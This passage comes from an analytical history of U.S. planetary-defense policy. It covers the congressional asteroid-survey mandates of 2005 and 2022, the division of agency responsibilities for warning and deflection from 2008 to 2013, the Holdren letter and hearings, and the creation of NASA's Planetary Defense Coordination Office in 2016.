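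Part of this success came from a change in the estimated total. NASA's 2003 study team had put the number of large objects at about 1,100. If that had been right, 862 would have been only 78 percent, well short of NASA's goal. But the lower estimate has held up. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports 874 found and about 50 left to find. The teams had added only about a dozen in eleven years of searching with better telescopes, as one would expect if very few remained.

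### The 2005 act

At the 2002 hearing, members also asked what NASA should do next. *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), the House Committee on Science's report on the bill that followed, summarizes the answers. David Morrison, who had led the 1992 workshop, said the next logical step was to search for objects that could kill millions of people. Weiler thought it was too early to set a goal for smaller objects. He added that NASA should have no part in such a survey if it used ground-based telescopes, because the agency was primarily for space missions. Joseph Burns, a professor of engineering and astronomy at Cornell, disagreed and cited NASA's experience with ground-based telescopes.

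Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican congressman from California, introduced a survey bill in June 2004 and, after it stalled, again in March 2005. He named it after George Brown, a former chairman of the science committee. That May, he told the committee that an asteroid 350 yards wide, now called Apophis, would pass Earth in 2029 at less than a tenth of the Moon's distance. He said an asteroid of this kind could flatten an area the size of Texas.

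Rohrabacher dated the discovery of Apophis to December 2004, six months after he had first introduced his proposal, so the asteroid cannot have prompted the bill. NASA's study team had already made the case for a search for smaller objects in 2003. Apophis was still a good argument for the bill and probably helped it through committee, where the chairman remarked on the recent publicity. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, without amendments.

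The bill changed before it became law on 30 December 2005 as part of NASA's authorization act. The committee's version covered objects of 100 metres and larger and authorized $20 million for each of two years. The final act raised the threshold to 140 metres, the figure from the 2003 study, and its survey section included no specific funding amount. Even the original $40 million would have covered only a small part of the cost. The 2003 team had estimated that a system that could meet the goal within 20 years would cost at least $236 million.

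Under the act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs*, the NASA Administrator "shall plan, develop, and implement" a survey program for objects of at least 140 metres. A separate sentence sets "the goal" of completing 90 percent of the catalogue within 15 years. On a plain reading, the act required NASA to run the survey but not to meet the deadline. The act also measures completeness against "statistically predicted populations", so the number of asteroids NASA needs to find to reach 90 percent changes whenever astronomers revise their estimates.

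The act also changed NASA's statutory purposes. Congress declared that NASA should use its "unique competence" to find and study these objects so that it could offer "warning and mitigation" of the danger. Three years earlier, NASA's head of space science had treated much of this work as someone else's job. After 2005, the agency could no longer argue that finding hazardous asteroids lay outside its mission. Under the four tests of ownership, NASA now had a clear duty to find asteroids but lacked the resources to do so.

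Congress set only limited checks on progress. It required NASA to report within a year, with a recommended method and a proposed budget, and again in the fifth year. NASA's list of planetary defense documents places the first report under March 2007, about two months after the deadline. NASA described several ways to do the survey but told Congress that it could not start a new program within its existing budget. It received no new money for the survey in the next two years.

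The 2005 act required no further reports after the fifth-year report, although the deadline for the goal was still ten years away. The committee's bill had asked for annual reports for five years. Congress did not permanently require yearly reports until 2017, three years before the deadline.

### The 2022 act

The deadline passed on 30 December 2020 with well under half of the objects found. Another NASA authorization act became law in August 2022 as part of the CHIPS and Science Act. In its findings, Congress acknowledged that NASA had not met the 2005 goal. It did not set a new deadline for finding 90 percent of the objects. It focused instead on NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope intended to reach that goal, which the National Academies had recommended in 2019.

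Asteroids absorb sunlight and give off heat, so an infrared telescope can detect dark ones that reflect little visible light. The heat also gives a better measure of an asteroid's size, because in visible light a small, bright asteroid can look the same as a large, dark one. An infrared telescope in space can also point closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can.

The act requires NASA to continue developing the telescope so that it is ready for launch by 30 March 2026 "or the earliest practicable date", a qualification that greatly weakens the deadline. Three months after the act became law, NASA set a launch date of no later than June 2028, mainly for funding reasons.

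The priority for NEO Surveyor has even less legal force. Congress wrote that the Administrator should put the mission's public safety role first and should not delay it because other planetary missions had gone over budget. Such a delay was a real risk, since the telescope competes with those missions for money. But the passage appears under the heading "Sense of Congress", so NASA can depart from it without breaking the law.

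The reporting requirement is firmer. NASA missed the goal of a 90 percent complete catalogue, and until it meets that goal it must report to two committees every year on its progress on the survey and the telescope, its work with other countries, and the planetary defense office's activities and spending. The U.S. Code as it stood in 2019 already required annual reports on survey progress and spending, under the act of 2017, although the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) describes the reporting requirement as an addition made by the 2022 act. The 2022 act added the telescope to the reports and required them to continue until NASA meets the goal.

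### How much of the catalogue is complete

In April 2025 NASA estimated that it had found about 45 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres and larger, half of the 90 percent that Congress had wanted it to find by 2020. By August it had counted 11,373 such asteroids and estimated that about 14,000 remained to be found, which again puts the share found at about 45 percent.

NASA's August 2025 count is the most recent one that separates the objects by size. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) gives totals of 40,529 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes and 3,398 near-Earth objects found since the start of 2025. Most of the new objects are small. If astronomers have continued to find about 400 objects of 140 metres or more a year, the catalogue of objects that size would be between 46 and 47 percent complete by autumn 2026.

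NASA's auditor has published two different figures for 2014. The September 2014 audit gives about 10 percent for objects of 140 metres and larger, while the 2025 audit gives 24 percent for the same month. Neither audit explains the difference, but the discovery figures suggest a likely cause.

The August 2025 count implies a total of about 25,400 objects. If astronomers had found 24 percent of these by September 2014, they had about 6,100. To reach 11,373 eleven years later, they would have had to find about 480 a year, close to the reported rate. If they had found only 10 percent, or about 2,500, they would have needed about 800 a year, far more than they reported in either 2014 or 2024. So astronomers had probably found about 6,000 by then, and the estimated total has changed since.

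If 6,100 objects were 10 percent of the total, the total would be about 61,000. Estimates of this size were once common. The 2003 team's rule that there are five times as many objects at half the diameter gives roughly 100,000 objects over 140 metres. Astronomers later concluded that there were far fewer. The 10 percent figure was probably based on an older estimate of the total, and the 24 percent figure was probably recalculated from a newer one.

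On a consistent estimate of the total, NASA's coverage rose from 24 to 45 percent in about ten years, or about two percentage points a year. Comparing the 10 percent in the first audit with the 45 percent in the second would overstate the gain as more than a quadrupling, because the two audits used different estimates of the total.

The rate of discovery has also fallen. Astronomers found nearly 500 objects of 140 metres and larger in 2014 and about 400 in 2024. Observatory staff told the NASA Office of Inspector General that the number varies with the weather, the age of the facilities, maintenance problems and which objects each telescope can see. The survey equipment is more than 21 years old on average. Two cameras at Pan-STARRS, a major survey in Hawaii, need replacing, and manufacturers no longer make some of the spare parts. At the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, much of the small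 staff may soon retire.

These problems are real, but at least part of the decline happened simply because fewer objects remain to be found. By the figures above, the catalogue was missing about 19,300 objects in 2014 and about 14,000 in 2025. That number fell by about a quarter while yearly finds fell by about a fifth, so the surveys were finding roughly the same share of the remaining objects each year, between 2 and 3 percent. Old equipment better explains why that share has not risen, even though the program's budget grew tenfold between 2009 and 2014.

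At 400 a year, astronomers would reach 90 percent in the mid-2050s. NEO Surveyor should get them there much sooner. NASA requires it to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres within five years, and hopes for 90 percent within twelve. If it launches in mid-2028 and works as planned, astronomers would reach 90 percent in about 2040, twenty years after Congress's deadline. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a large new telescope in Chile, should also find many of the undiscovered asteroids.

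Completeness also depends greatly on the range of sizes. Sky at Night Magazine's *We've now found 40,000 asteroids that could pose a threat to Earth* reports that astronomers have found only about 30 percent of asteroids between 100 and 300 metres across. These are much more numerous than larger ones, and fainter. A 140-metre asteroid reflects about one-fiftieth as much light as a one-kilometre asteroid at the same distance and with the same surface.

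According to NASA JPL's *Asteroid Watch*, no known object poses a significant threat of impact for the next hundred years or more. That finding covers nearly all asteroids over 1 kilometre but fewer than half of those just over 140 metres, because the surveys have not yet found the rest.

### What a countable goal achieved without money

NASA met the goal for 1-kilometre objects on about $4 million a year, but missed the goal for 140-metre objects even after annual funding had grown to ten times that. The first goal was much easier to meet because large asteroids are bright and the Air Force had already paid to develop the technology that found many of them. Finding the smaller ones required new telescopes, which the 2005 act did not provide. Legal force does not explain the difference, since the second goal was more binding than the first.

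The goal also came without a plan for meeting it. When auditors examined the program in 2014, they found no schedule, no cost estimate and no way to predict when it would reach 90 percent. The program executive described his main objective as finding as many asteroids as possible as quickly as possible. That objective has no target or deadline, so an office can pursue it on any budget without ever failing to meet it.

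Because the goal was a number with a deadline, it was clear in 2014 that NASA would miss it, and in 2020 that it had. In September 2020 the Inspector General recommended that NASA ask Congress for the money to finish the survey. NASA agreed, and in November 2022 it committed to funding NEO Surveyor. The National Academies had also cited the requirements of the 2005 act to justify the telescope. Scientists had wanted such a telescope anyway, so it is hard to know whether NASA would have built it without the goal. But the goal gave the telescope's supporters a legal requirement to cite and auditors a way to measure NASA's shortfall.

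NASA took almost seventeen years after the act to commit to paying for the telescope. Congress had set no penalty for missing the deadline, and NASA could acknowledge the shortfall each year without having to correct it.

The 2025 audit uses the 90 percent target as its example of a good goal because it has a quantity and a date. Other parts of planetary defense have no such measure. The audit's weaker example is one of NASA's current aims, to increase its contributions to international cooperation. That aim doesn't specify how large the increase must be, so NASA could claim to have met it after one extra meeting.

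A numerical goal also leaves out whatever falls below its threshold. In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres across on the day it passed well inside the Moon's orbit. It could have destroyed a city, but finding it years earlier would not have counted toward NASA's goal under the 2005 act. In 2017 Congress told NASA to assess what it would take to extend the search below 140 metres, but it has not changed the threshold.

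## Dividing responsibility among federal agencies, 2008 to 2013

The 2005 act gave NASA a duty to find hazardous asteroids, but no agency had a duty to stop one. On deflection, the U.S. Congress had required only that NASA's first report on the survey analyse ways to "divert an object on a likely collision course with Earth". NASA delivered the report in March 2007. The government had still not decided which agency should build the spacecraft or who could order a launch.

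People outside government wanted Congress to take a broader interest. *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003) had gone to the leaders of the House and Senate committees that handle science and spending. In November 2007, the former astronaut Russell Schweickart testified at a House subcommittee hearing on NASA's report (*Testimony of Russell Schweickart, Hearing on Near-Earth Objects*, 2007). He spoke for the B612 Foundation, a private group that astronauts, astronomers and engineers had founded in 2002 to promote ways of diverting asteroids. Eleven months later, Congress passed a law that took up the question of which agencies should be responsible.

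### From "recommend" to "assign"

Congress stated in the *NASA Authorization Act of 2008, Title VIII* that the time needed to remove an impact threat is "measured in decades", and that procedures and resources must be in place "well before a collision threat becomes known". By that reasoning, the government had to choose an agency to deal with a dangerous asteroid before one was found.

Section 804 gave the director of OSTP, the White House science office, two years to develop a policy for notifying federal agencies and emergency services of an impending impact. He also had to "recommend a Federal agency or agencies to be responsible for" protecting the United States from an object expected to hit Earth and carrying out a deflection campaign if one became necessary, by the same deadline. This wording allowed him to recommend one agency for shelter and relief and another for deflection.

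The 2008 act became law on 15 October 2008, according to the notes to *51 U.S.C. § 71103*, so the recommendation was due by 15 October 2010. Four days before that deadline, and before he had answered, another NASA authorization act became law. Its section 808, which appears in the U.S. Code, repeated the two tasks in stronger terms.

| | 2008 act, section 804 | 2010 act, section 808 |
|---|---|---|
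| Notification policy | Develop it | Implement it |
| Responsible agency or agencies | Recommend | Assign |
| What the agency would do | Protect the United States and carry out any deflection campaign | Protect the United States and work with other countries |
| Deadline | 15 October 2010 | Before 30 September 2012 |

The change from "recommend" to "assign" matters because a recommendation creates no duty. OSTP could comply with the 2008 act by sending Congress a letter, and no agency would have to change what it did. To comply with the 2010 act, OSTP had to give at least one agency a responsibility, which is the first of the four tests of ownership.

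The 2010 clause was also weaker because Congress dropped the explicit reference to deflection. "Protecting the United States" naturally includes stopping an asteroid, but an official who wanted a narrow reading could take it to mean only evacuation and relief. Congress gave the task to OSTP, which was badly placed to carry it out. OSTP advises the President and coordinates science policy across the government, but it does not command the Defense Department or control NASA's budget. Its director could enforce an assignment only with the President's support. The act set no penalty for missing the deadline. The clause remains in the U.S. Code at 42 U.S.C. § 18387.

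### The advice of 2010

Two groups of experts reported while OSTP was working on its answer. The larger study was the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth*. The astronomer A'Hearn, who had chaired its panel on mitigation, told a House committee that Congress had ordered the study through the appropriations act for 2008 (A'Hearn 2013, *Threats from Space*).

The National Research Council found that existing telescopes could not complete the survey of 140-metre objects by the 2020 deadline. It set out two ways to finish after the deadline. A space telescope and a suitable ground-based telescope together could finish fastest, perhaps as early as 2022 if funding came quickly. A large ground-based telescope alone would cost less and could finish before 2030.

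The council described four methods of mitigation: civil defense, meaning evacuation and shelter; using a spacecraft to push or pull an asteroid gently over many years; hitting it with a spacecraft at high speed; and sending a nuclear explosive to it. The council concluded that no single method would work against every object, though civil defense would have a part in every case. If Congress chose to pay for a serious research program, the council wanted the first space mission to test the high-speed collision.

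These findings made it harder to put one agency in charge of mitigation. The work might require nuclear explosives, which the Departments of Energy and Defense manage, as well as the skills of FEMA and NASA. An agency responsible for all of it would have needed people and equipment from at least two others.

The council called existing arrangements in the United States and abroad largely ad hoc and informal. It recommended that the United States take the lead in organizing an international body to help draw up a detailed plan for the hazard. It also noted that a single nation could deal with this threat alone, which is not true of most other global threats.

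The other report came from a seven-member task force on planetary defense that the NASA Advisory Council set up in April 2010. Schweickart and another former astronaut, Thomas Jones, chaired it. The other members were the planetary scientists Richard Binzel and Clark Chapman; Brian Wilcox, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL); Donald Yeomans, who managed JPL's NEO Program Office; and Lindley Johnson, who ran the search program from NASA headquarters.

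They knew the subject well, but they were not neutral about which agency should have the job. Three of the seven worked for NASA or its laboratory, and Schweickart chaired a foundation that campaigned for asteroid deflection. The report that the NASA Advisory Council (2010) accepted on 6 October assumed that the White House would give NASA the lead, though some of its recommendations would apply to another agency if the White House chose one instead. The report is therefore useful on how to organize planetary defense inside NASA, but it did not compare NASA with the alternatives.

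Its central proposal was a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, led by an officer who would report directly to the NASA Administrator. The officer would have a small staff and could borrow people from elsewhere in the agency. The office would have its own budget line of $250 million to $300 million a year for the first decade, so that NASA would not have to take the money from science or exploration. The officer would prepare this budget, distribute the money to NASA's directorates and projects, and oversee how they used it. The office would also represent NASA in dealings with other agencies and countries, and approve any public statement about an impact threat.

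The task force's main reason for acting soon was uncertainty about orbits. As telescopes found more small asteroids, astronomers would more often report one with a worrying but uncertain chance of hitting Earth. The task force expected such reports to continue for at least two decades, and found that the country had no clear policy for handling them. Its example was an asteroid with a 2 percent chance of impact decades ahead. If officials waited until further observations raised the chance to 50 percent, deflection would cost far more and might no longer be possible. If they acted at 2 percent, they would probably spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an asteroid that would have missed anyway. A permanent office could make such dilemmas less common by paying for better tracking, and prepare officials for the rest.

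A single point of contact also had practical advantages. The task force observed that disaster managers had done little work on asteroid impacts and that NASA was not well versed in civil defense, so somebody had to bring the two together before an emergency. Inside NASA, a scientific mission to an asteroid could measure its density and internal structure at little extra cost, which would help anyone who later had to deflect a similar one. But somebody with influence had to ask for these measurements while engineers were still designing the mission.

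### Holdren's letter of October 2010

John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser and the director of OSTP, answered on 15 October 2010, the last day the 2008 act allowed, in letters to the Senate and House committees responsible for NASA. The House letter was ten pages long.

NASA received the most duties. It would continue to lead the search for near-Earth objects and would give the first notice of an impact threat after checking with others who detect them. *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats*, an account on the news site SpacePolicyOnline, reports that the notice would go to FEMA's operations center, the Defense Department's Joint Space Operations Center, the State Department and the relevant White House offices. NASA would then send updates until one day before the predicted impact, according to Reich's *NASA to lead global asteroid response*. Holdren also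 put NASA in charge of deflection research, in coordination with the Defense Department and FEMA.

FEMA would pass the warning to state and local officials and lead the response on the ground. Holdren wanted the agency to use its existing channels. SpaceNews reported that these included the National Warning System, which the government had built to alert Americans to a nuclear attack.

The State Department would inform other countries and the United Nations. It had already warned foreign governments about falling satellites, including USA-193, a failed spy satellite that a US Navy missile destroyed. Holdren wrote that the United States had a vital role in such warnings even when the risk to its own territory was low, because it led the world in detection.

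The Defense Department would have a duty to help NASA with any deflection plan that needed military resources, but Holdren did not specify when the department would take over or who would decide that it should. He also asked the agencies to consult private companies and other governments, and proposed that senior officials rehearse their response to an impact together.

In the letter, Holdren did not answer the second half of section 804, because he recommended no agency to carry out a deflection campaign. He wrote that the government's assessment of deflection was "at an early stage of development and not yet ready for implementation", and that new information might lead to "different philosophies on agency roles and responsibilities".

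Press reports differed on how much he had settled. Reich's headline said NASA would lead a global response, while SpacePolicyOnline emphasized that nobody was in charge of deflecting an asteroid. Both readings fit the letter, because leading the research is a real responsibility but a much smaller one than leading the deflection. Chapman told SpaceNews that the letter was the most detailed consideration the US government had yet given to its response. Schweickart called it "a major step forward", partly because NASA could now cite its new duties when asking Congress for money. Jones, his co-chairman, wanted OSTP to revisit the question as NASA tested deflection in space, and to name an agency for a demonstration.

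### Was the 2012 deadline met?

On 19 March 2013, almost six months after the deadline of 30 September 2012, the House science committee held a hearing and asked who was responsible. The Chelyabinsk explosion had occurred a month earlier. Holdren testified along with Charles Bolden, the NASA Administrator, and General William Shelton, who headed Air Force Space Command.

In *Prepared Statement By OSTP Director Holdren at a House Hearing*, Holdren (2013) acknowledged that the 2010 act had directed OSTP to assign responsibility. In response, he pointed to his letter of October 2010, which he described as an approach for "delegating responsibility" that OSTP had developed with the national security staff and the White House budget office. But that letter replied to the 2008 act, and in it he had declined to name an agency for deflection. He also cited the President's space policy of June 2010,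 which directs NASA to "detect, track, catalog, and characterize" near-Earth objects but does not list deflection among those tasks.

The committee's senior Democrat, Eddie Bernice Johnson, asked Holdren which agency had overall responsibility. He replied that NASA's responsibility for detection and notification was "unambiguous" (transcript in House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Threats from Space*, 2013). He thought it made no sense to choose an agency for deflection in advance, because the right one would depend on the asteroid's size and the time available. In his view, NASA should lead some missions and the Defense Department others. When Johnson asked who would decide, Holdren said the agencies "would certainly all come together".

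Bill Posey, a Republican from Florida, complained that after several minutes of talk nobody had told the committee who was in charge. Holdren thought it depended on the asteroid. Bolden later said he had no doubt who was in charge, and that he would go to Holdren, who would pull the team together. Shelton, asked about his command's readiness to handle near-Earth objects, answered, "That is NASA's responsibility."

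Holdren's argument was partly right. Towing an asteroid with a spacecraft for ten years and setting off a nuclear explosion a few months before impact are very different operations, and it would be foolish to commit to one agency for both. But his argument addresses only who should command a mission, not who should make sure that one is possible. Bolden first guessed that NASA would need four or five years to launch a mission, even with unlimited money. Someone therefore had to pay for tests, keep designs ready and work out the decisions before astronomers found a threatening asteroid, instead of waiting to call a meeting afterward.

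Posey suggested an answer to this difficulty when he asked the witnesses to come back with a list of who would be in charge in each kind of case. The list could have put NASA in charge when there were decades of warning and the Defense Department when only a nuclear explosive would work. This would have been consistent with Holdren's point that cases differ, and the 2010 act allowed responsibility to be divided, since Congress had written "agency or agencies".

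Even the warning arrangements were unfinished. Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, asked whether the government had a procedure for telling the public about a devastating impact. Holdren expected senior officials to gather in the White House Situation Room within minutes and discuss whom to tell. He did not know whether FEMA, which would be responsible for telling the public, had a formal procedure. In his written statement, he said OSTP was still working with the agencies to "draft plans and procedures".

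In 2008 the White House, NASA and the Air Force ran what Holdren's statement calls the first disaster and deflection exercise, with officials from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Missile Defense Agency and the Department of Energy. When Posey asked how it had gone, Holdren instead described a spacecraft hitting a medium-sized asteroid. He may have been thinking of NASA's Deep Impact probe, which hit a comet in 2005. Holdren had the task of assigning responsibility among the agencies, but he did not seem familiar with the only exercise that had tested how they would share it. He told the committee that another exercise was due in April.

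OSTP therefore met part of its obligation. NASA was clearly responsible for giving the first warning, and FEMA and the State Department for passing it on, although the procedures were incomplete. On a plain reading, OSTP missed the deadline for assigning an agency to protect the country. The act also allowed OSTP to divide duties among several agencies, and the letter could be defended as doing so, except for deflection. Holdren was still arguing in 2013 that no agency should be made responsible for deflection in advance.

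### NASA or someone else

NASA had the strongest claim to lead because the other agencies depended on what it knew. Bolden told the committee that NASA was responsible for about 98 percent of all near-Earth object discoveries. Four weeks before the hearing, the 40-metre asteroid 2012 DA14 passed closer to Earth than some communications satellites, and the Air Force used JPL's tracking data to check that its own satellites were safe. Most deflection methods also require steering a spacecraft to a small object millions of kilometres away, and NASA was the only American agency that had done this.

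The objections concerned NASA's priorities, money and powers. Lamar Smith, the committee's Republican chairman, said that detecting asteroids "should not be the primary mission of NASA" and hoped the private sector would contribute. Johnson feared that new asteroid projects would take money from other NASA programs. Asked about using a weapon against an asteroid found late, Bolden replied that it was no longer his business: "I don't do bombs and rockets." NASA also could not give orders to FEMA or the military.

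Bolden himself raised an objection that received less attention. Congress had barred NASA from dealing directly with China, and he said NASA was the only federal agency under such a ban. An asteroid threat might well require China's cooperation, or at least its consent to a launch that other countries could mistake for an attack. The State Department could speak to China on NASA's behalf, but that would be awkward for engineers who need to share orbits and plans quickly.

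The Defense Department had much more money than NASA, a chain of command that operates around the clock, and access to nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion might be the only method with enough energy to stop a large asteroid on short warning, as Shelton agreed. His testimony was nonetheless the best argument against giving his department the lead. The department's sensors tracked objects in orbit around Earth, and it learned about 2012 DA14 from NASA. Its missile-warning satellites detected the Chelyabinsk explosion only as it happened. The department could have built better sensors for distant asteroids, but that would have duplicated NASA's work in an organization with other priorities.

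Military leadership would also have made other countries more suspicious. Elizabeth Esty, a Democrat from Connecticut, worried that foreign governments would feel threatened if they thought the United States might use asteroid technology for other purposes. They had some reason to think so, because her Republican colleague Steve Stockman submitted a statement arguing for American leadership partly on the grounds that technology for altering an asteroid's course "could have military applications".

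A new agency would have avoided some of these conflicts, since planetary defense would not have competed with Mars missions or missile warning. No witness proposed one, and Holdren's approach was to use existing channels. A separate agency would have had to build its own telescopes and spacecraft or borrow them from NASA, for a hazard that might not require action for centuries. The task force wanted many of the same benefits from a small office inside NASA.

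Bolden and Holdren both cited a private project as part of the answer to the survey problem. The B612 Foundation planned to build Sentinel, an infrared space telescope, with about half a billion dollars from donors. At a second hearing in April, Johnson objected that the government was hoping a charity would do what it was unwilling to pay for itself. She was right to worry, because the foundation failed to raise the money and never built the telescope. A private group can contribute a great deal to planetary defense, but Congress could not have held B612 to account for that failure.

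The case for an international body is that an asteroid can hit any country, and a partly successful deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another. In February 2013, delegates to the United Nations committee on outer space met in Vienna and agreed to set up an international asteroid warning network and a second group to deal with deflection. Holdren and Bolden both welcomed the agreement.

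The main objection was that other countries had contributed little. Ralph Hall, a Texas Republican who had served on the committee since 1981, remembered inviting foreign governments to an earlier hearing on asteroids. He said they were willing to attend but not to pay, and none came. Holdren insisted that telescopes in Europe and elsewhere contributed meaningfully, though he could not give Congress a breakdown of the funding. An international body without spacecraft would still have had to ask NASA or another national agency to carry out a deflection, but it could help governments agree on a plan, which was roughly what the National Research Council had recommended.

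Judging by the evidence from 2010 and 2013, NASA was the best choice to coordinate planetary defense and to lead most kinds of deflection. The case for making it solely responsible was weak because it could not run an evacuation or control a nuclear weapon. Holdren could have accepted both points and still assigned NASA to prepare for deflection.

### Who owned the hazard in 2013

The answer differed for each of the four jobs of planetary defense.

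| Job | Duty | Authority | Resources | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | NASA, by law | Yes | Too little to meet the 2020 goal | To Congress, against a numerical goal |
| Warning | NASA, FEMA and State, by White House letter | Mostly, with the public procedure unclear | Existing channels | To Congress, but with no measure of readiness |
| Deflecting | NASA for research, nobody for the mission | Undecided | No mission ready | Nobody in particular |
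| Responding | FEMA, as in other disasters | As in other disasters | General disaster staff and funds | For disaster relief in general |

NASA came closest to ownership in the search for asteroids, where it lacked only sufficient resources. Bolden estimated that, at the budgets of the time, NASA would find 90 percent of the 140-metre objects by 2030. The estimate was too optimistic, since the catalogue was only about halfway to that goal in 2025.

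Warning had improved most since 2001, when Brian Marsden had no idea whom in the government to call about an impending impact. By 2013 the duty to warn had been assigned, but it was less secure than NASA's duty to search. It came from a presidential adviser's letter, so a later administration could change it without asking Congress. FEMA's general duty to respond to disasters covered asteroid impacts, but Holdren could tell the committee only that the agencies were still working out how to respond to different kinds of impact.

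Deflection failed all four tests. NASA had to study it, but no agency would have been at fault if the country had found a dangerous asteroid and been unable to move it. The administration expected to develop many of the necessary skills through a plan to send astronauts to an asteroid by 2025. Holdren argued that this mission would require much of the same planning and navigation as a deflection, but NASA never flew it. Planetary defense had been only a secondary benefit of the plan, so when the plan changed, nobody had a duty to develop those skills another way.

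Congress was partly responsible for this too. When Posey asked what the government would do if an asteroid were due to hit New York in three weeks, Bolden told him to pray, and explained that for decades the money for preparation "did not come". The 2010 act had required OSTP to assign responsibility, but OSTP could not provide that money. NASA did not adopt the task force's proposal for a coordination office until January 2016, more than five years after the report.

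## The 2016 office, its powers and its staff

In September 2014 NASA's asteroid program had one employee at headquarters, its program executive, Lindley Johnson. He had served on the task force that proposed the PDCO in 2010. On 7 January 2016 NASA announced that it had created the office and that Johnson would lead it as Planetary Defense Officer. In the five years since the proposal, an asteroid had exploded over Chelyabinsk, and auditors had criticized how NASA ran Johnson's program.

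### Why the office came in 2016

The Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013 drew the attention of Congress, and the House science committee held two hearings on asteroids within about two months. Three years later, NASA's *Planetary Defense Coordination Office Brief* (Johnson, 2016) presented the first hearing as evidence of national interest in the hazard. In the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's announcement of the new office, *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* (2016), NASA's head of science, John Grunsfeld, called Chelyabinsk a reminder to "remain vigilant". He also mentioned the "Halloween Asteroid", which was about 600 metres across and passed a little beyond the Moon's distance on 31 October 2015, three weeks after astronomers found it.

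It is harder to name a decision that Chelyabinsk caused. Congress did not pass an act creating an office after the hearings. The asteroid program's budget had grown fivefold before the explosion, although it doubled again in fiscal year 2014. NASA had also awarded a grant in January 2013, a month before Chelyabinsk, for ATLAS, a set of telescopes designed to give about a week's warning of an asteroid 50 yards across.

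The audit had a more direct effect. The NASA Office of Inspector General began it in September 2013, seven months after the Chelyabinsk explosion, and put a photograph of the meteor near the front of the report. The explosion may therefore have helped indirectly, by making a small grant program seem worth auditing. But the auditors found a management problem that would have existed anyway.

Johnson was overseeing 64 grants, purchase orders and contract orders, nine of them worth more than $1 million a year, with no staff. He checked the proposals, chose the reviewers, recommended which projects to fund and monitored the work. He said his superiors had always followed his recommendations. The auditors found no fraud but warned that it was risky to let one person control every step.

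The lack of staff also affected how NASA spent the money. Three of the ten largest awards were grants for the Arecibo radar and the ATLAS telescopes, although most of the money went on building and running facilities. The auditors thought NASA should have used contracts, which give the government more control over results. Johnson told them that formal procurement was difficult without staff.

Grants could leave Johnson with little leverage. The director of the Minor Planet Center complained that its host institution had not provided an emergency generator, but NASA's grant required so little of the host that Johnson could not solve the problem.

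The auditors recommended a formal program with a strategic plan, a schedule and cost estimates, and a study of its staffing needs. Johnson thought the program needed at least four to six full-time posts. NASA accepted the recommendations and promised the plan by 1 September 2015. It announced the PDCO four months after that date. The NASA Office of Inspector General reported in its 2025 audit that officials had used the recommendation for a formal program to justify creating the PDCO.

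The auditors wanted NASA to manage its asteroid program by the rules it already applied to other research programs. NASA could have complied without creating a planetary defense office, by writing a plan and hiring a few people. But officials already had the 2010 proposal for an office that would also deal with deflection and emergencies, and the audit gave them an opportunity to adopt part of it. NASA credits Johnson, who managed the program the auditors had criticized, with leading this effort. Chelyabinsk probably made the office easier to approve, but the audit better explains the timing, because a senior official had to answer it in writing and commit to dates.

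### What NASA created

Johnson described the office's mission as leading national and international efforts to detect possible impacts, estimate their effects and develop ways to reduce the harm to people. This was much broader than the NEO Observations Program, the search program he had been running. That program continued inside the office and still pays for telescopes, orbit calculation and related research. Johnson's organization chart added one branch for emergency response and relations with other agencies, and another for research on deflection. He put the staff at the equivalent of about five full-time employees.

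The office ranked much lower in NASA than the 2010 task force had wanted. The new officer reported to the director of the Planetary Science Division rather than directly to the NASA Administrator. The director reported to the head of the Science Mission Directorate, which runs NASA's science missions. The first year's budget was $50 million, a fifth of the minimum the task force had proposed.

NASA created the office by its own decision, and the announcement cites no new act of Congress. The 2005 act gave the NASA Administrator the legal duty to search for asteroids, and the PDCO carried it out on his behalf. Congress later recognized the office in law by including it in the yearly reports that the 2022 act requires.

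The PDCO has the most power over work that NASA pays for. It supervises all NASA-funded projects to find and study near-Earth objects, and it decides which surveys and research teams to support. It also funded DART, the 2022 deflection test. It has less control over the NEO Surveyor telescope. The PDCO's budget includes the telescope's funding, but the division's Flight Programs office manages the project and only reports its progress to the PDCO. When astronomers predict a possible impact, the PDCO drafts the official notice, and more senior NASA officials send it to the rest of the government.

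Outside NASA, the office can only coordinate. By 2025 NASA had signed memorandums of understanding on planetary defense with the Space Force, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, and a charter with FEMA. This was progress, because in 2014 its only formal partners on asteroids had been a private foundation and a company. But the three memorandums are not binding. The auditors pointed out that NASA could sign more detailed agreements that commit money, equipment or services.

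Radar shows the limits of coordination. A few minutes of radar observation can fix an asteroid's orbit well enough that astronomers do not lose the object. The National Science Foundation's radar telescope at Arecibo collapsed in December 2020 after poor maintenance. That left NASA's antenna at Goldstone in California as the main facility, but NASA uses it chiefly to communicate with spacecraft, so it is available to observe only 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year. NASA also planned to take the antenna out of service for maintenance from 2026 to 2028.

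A study that NASA paid for in 2023 concluded that a new national radar could meet the needs of several agencies. But NASA does not develop facilities on the ground, and the National Science Foundation does not develop facilities for planetary defense. By mid-2025 nobody had acted on the study. The PDCO could argue for a new radar, but it could not require either agency to build one.

### Three national strategies and a NASA plan

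The White House has tried to organize the agencies through written strategies. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, issued national strategies for planetary defense in 2016 and 2018 and a revised one in 2023. NASA opened its office before the first strategy appeared.

The 2023 strategy sets six goals for the government: find and study more objects, predict impacts better, develop technology for missions to asteroids, increase international cooperation, practise its emergency procedures, and improve cooperation among agencies. It gives roles to 17 federal bodies, but only NASA and the State Department have a role in all six goals.

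Work on deflection technology falls to NASA, the Space Force, the State and Commerce Departments and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. This division of labour is much fuller than the one in Holdren's 2010 letter, but it still covers only developing the technology, not carrying out a deflection.

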